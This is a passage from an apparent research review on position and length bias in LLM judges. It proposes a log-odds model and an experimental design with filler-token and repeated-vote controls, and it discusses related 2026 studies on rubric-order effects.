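In *BayesJudge*, the order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on summaries much less often than Claude Haiku 4.5's, in 329 cases compared with 908. But when GPT-4o-mini picked the same slot in both orders, it favored the second slot almost as strongly as Claude did, choosing it 91% of the time, compared with 99.9% for Claude and 64% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

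### Bias between equally good answers

A judge's bias is easiest to measure when neither answer is better, because a more accurate judge then has no advantage. Identical answers are too easy a test, since the judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* always called them a tie. Better test pairs would be two correct proofs that use different methods, or two answers on which human graders split evenly.

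The answers don't have to be exactly equal if the judge sees them in both orders. Let m be its preference for answer A on merit and b its pull towards the first slot, both in log-odds:

- Preference for the first slot when A comes first = b + m
- Preference for the first slot when B comes first = b − m

The average of the two log-odds is b. If the judge picks the first slot 80% of the time when A is there and 40% of the time when B is there, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so b is 0.49. Between two equal answers, this judge would pick the first about 62% of the time.

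As in the earlier model of cues, better judgment changes m but not b. But if reasoning strengthens every leaning the judge has, m and b will grow by the same factor, so researchers should report both. They would also need to run a reasoning judge many times on each pair, because the judge is usually nearly certain of its verdict by the end of a single reasoning trace.

Length bias is harder to measure this way, because moving an answer doesn't change its length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for how it is presented. Separating them requires outside information, such as human ratings, or a testable assumption. In the study's tests of 15 real judges, the cheap ones showed strong length bias and the frontier ones showed none. This is another reason not to attribute an improvement to reasoning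 when it may come from general capability.

Ties can also distort the comparison. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* defines consistency as (C + T)/N, where C is the number of pairs with the same winner in both orders, T is the number the judge calls equal in both orders, and N is the total. Suppose a judge picks the same winner in both orders for 60 of 100 pairs and reverses its choice for the other 40. If thinking leads it to call 30 of those 40 pairs equal in both orders, its consistency rises from 60% to 90%. Calling similar answers equal may be sensible, but the judge could still favour the first slot whenever it has to choose.

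### A decisive experiment

A good test of whether reasoning itself reduces bias would work like this:

1. Use one model with thinking on and off, with the same weights and sampling settings.
2. Assign each pair to a thinking budget at random before the model sees it, and record how many tokens the model actually uses.
3. Add two controls that use the same amount of computation without reasoning. In one, the model writes meaningless filler tokens before its verdict. In the other, it votes several times without thinking.
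4. Test equally good answers in both orders, along with pairs where one answer is known to be better.
5. Use questions and answers written after the model's training ended, so that it can't have seen them.

These are the main possible results for position bias:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| b falls with thinking but not with either control | Reasoning itself reduces the bias |
| b falls about as much with filler | The extra computation helps, whatever the text contains |
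| b stays the same, but fewer verdicts change on unequal pairs | Reasoning makes the judge more accurate |
| b rises | Reasoning strengthens the habit |

By a standard power calculation, the experiment would usually detect a fall from 62% to 56% in how often the judge picks the first of two equal answers if it had about 1,000 verdicts per setting.

#### Filler tokens

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) used a filler control on tasks other than judging, mostly maths. Four open models received a reasoning trace with the numbers hidden and had to give the answer. Fuller versions of the same reasoning improved accuracy, but filler of the same length produced none of that gain.

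They also compared shorter and longer solutions that a model had written for the same problem using the same plan. In 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions were no more accurate (a difference of −0.5 points). When longer solutions did help, the extra text tended to include checks, not just restatements. A judge may similarly benefit from checking an answer but not from describing it at greater length.

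Filler can help some models, though. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites tests in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that required it to connect three facts. So researchers can't assume that filler does nothing, especially in frontier models. Filler could also make a judge's scoring worse just because it is unusual text. A second control could give the judge its own reasoning about a different pair, which would at least look like text it normally writes.

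#### Repeated votes

Jayarao and colleagues compared thinking with repeated votes, but only for accuracy. Combining several votes took three times the computation of a single vote and raised the 4B judge's accuracy in the Reasoning category from 77.1% to 77.8%. Thinking took 2.45 times the computation and raised accuracy to 96.1%. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the gain in accuracy.

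Voting could make position bias worse. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 60% of the time, the majority of three votes will pick it about 65% of the time.

### The closest study so far

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, come closest to this experiment, although they studied the order of scores in a rubric and not the order of answers. Six open models scored texts from 1 to 5, with the descriptions of the five scores listed in ten different orders. Each score appeared twice in each place. The researchers then estimated how attractive each option was to the judge:

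u = γ + β + α

Here γ is how well the score fits the text, β is the judge's general preference for that score, and α is the effect of the score's position in the list. These terms separate position from content much as b and m do.

Asking for a step-by-step check reduced the spread of α by only 8%, from 0.377 to 0.347. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced it by 1%, and giving worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by 34%. But the standard prompt already asked for detailed written feedback before the score, so the 8% is the effect of making the reasoning more structured, rather than of adding reasoning where there was none.

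Raising the reasoning effort had a larger but uneven effect. On a set of stories, the χ² statistic for GPT-OSS-20B's position bias fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. Since χ² grows with the square of the effect, the bias roughly halved and then partly returned. However, χ² also falls when a judge becomes more confident in the right score, so greater accuracy could again explain the change. The researchers didn't report α for each level of effort, which would have helped show whether it does.

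In the same study, ten scores from a single order recovered just 8% of the improvement in agreement with humans that came from using ten different orders. Three different orders recovered 70%. This is a weak test of whether extra computation alone helps, because the judges always output their most likely next word, so the ten repeats were nearly identical.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that, when judges compared actual answers, greater reasoning depth improved consistency only slightly, while having judges write their own rubrics first cut inconsistency between the two answer orders by 16.1%. Its measure counts random changes as well as position bias, so neither result shows whether position bias itself became weaker. Estimating α or b at each level of effort, on the hard set of answers from a single model, would test this more directly.
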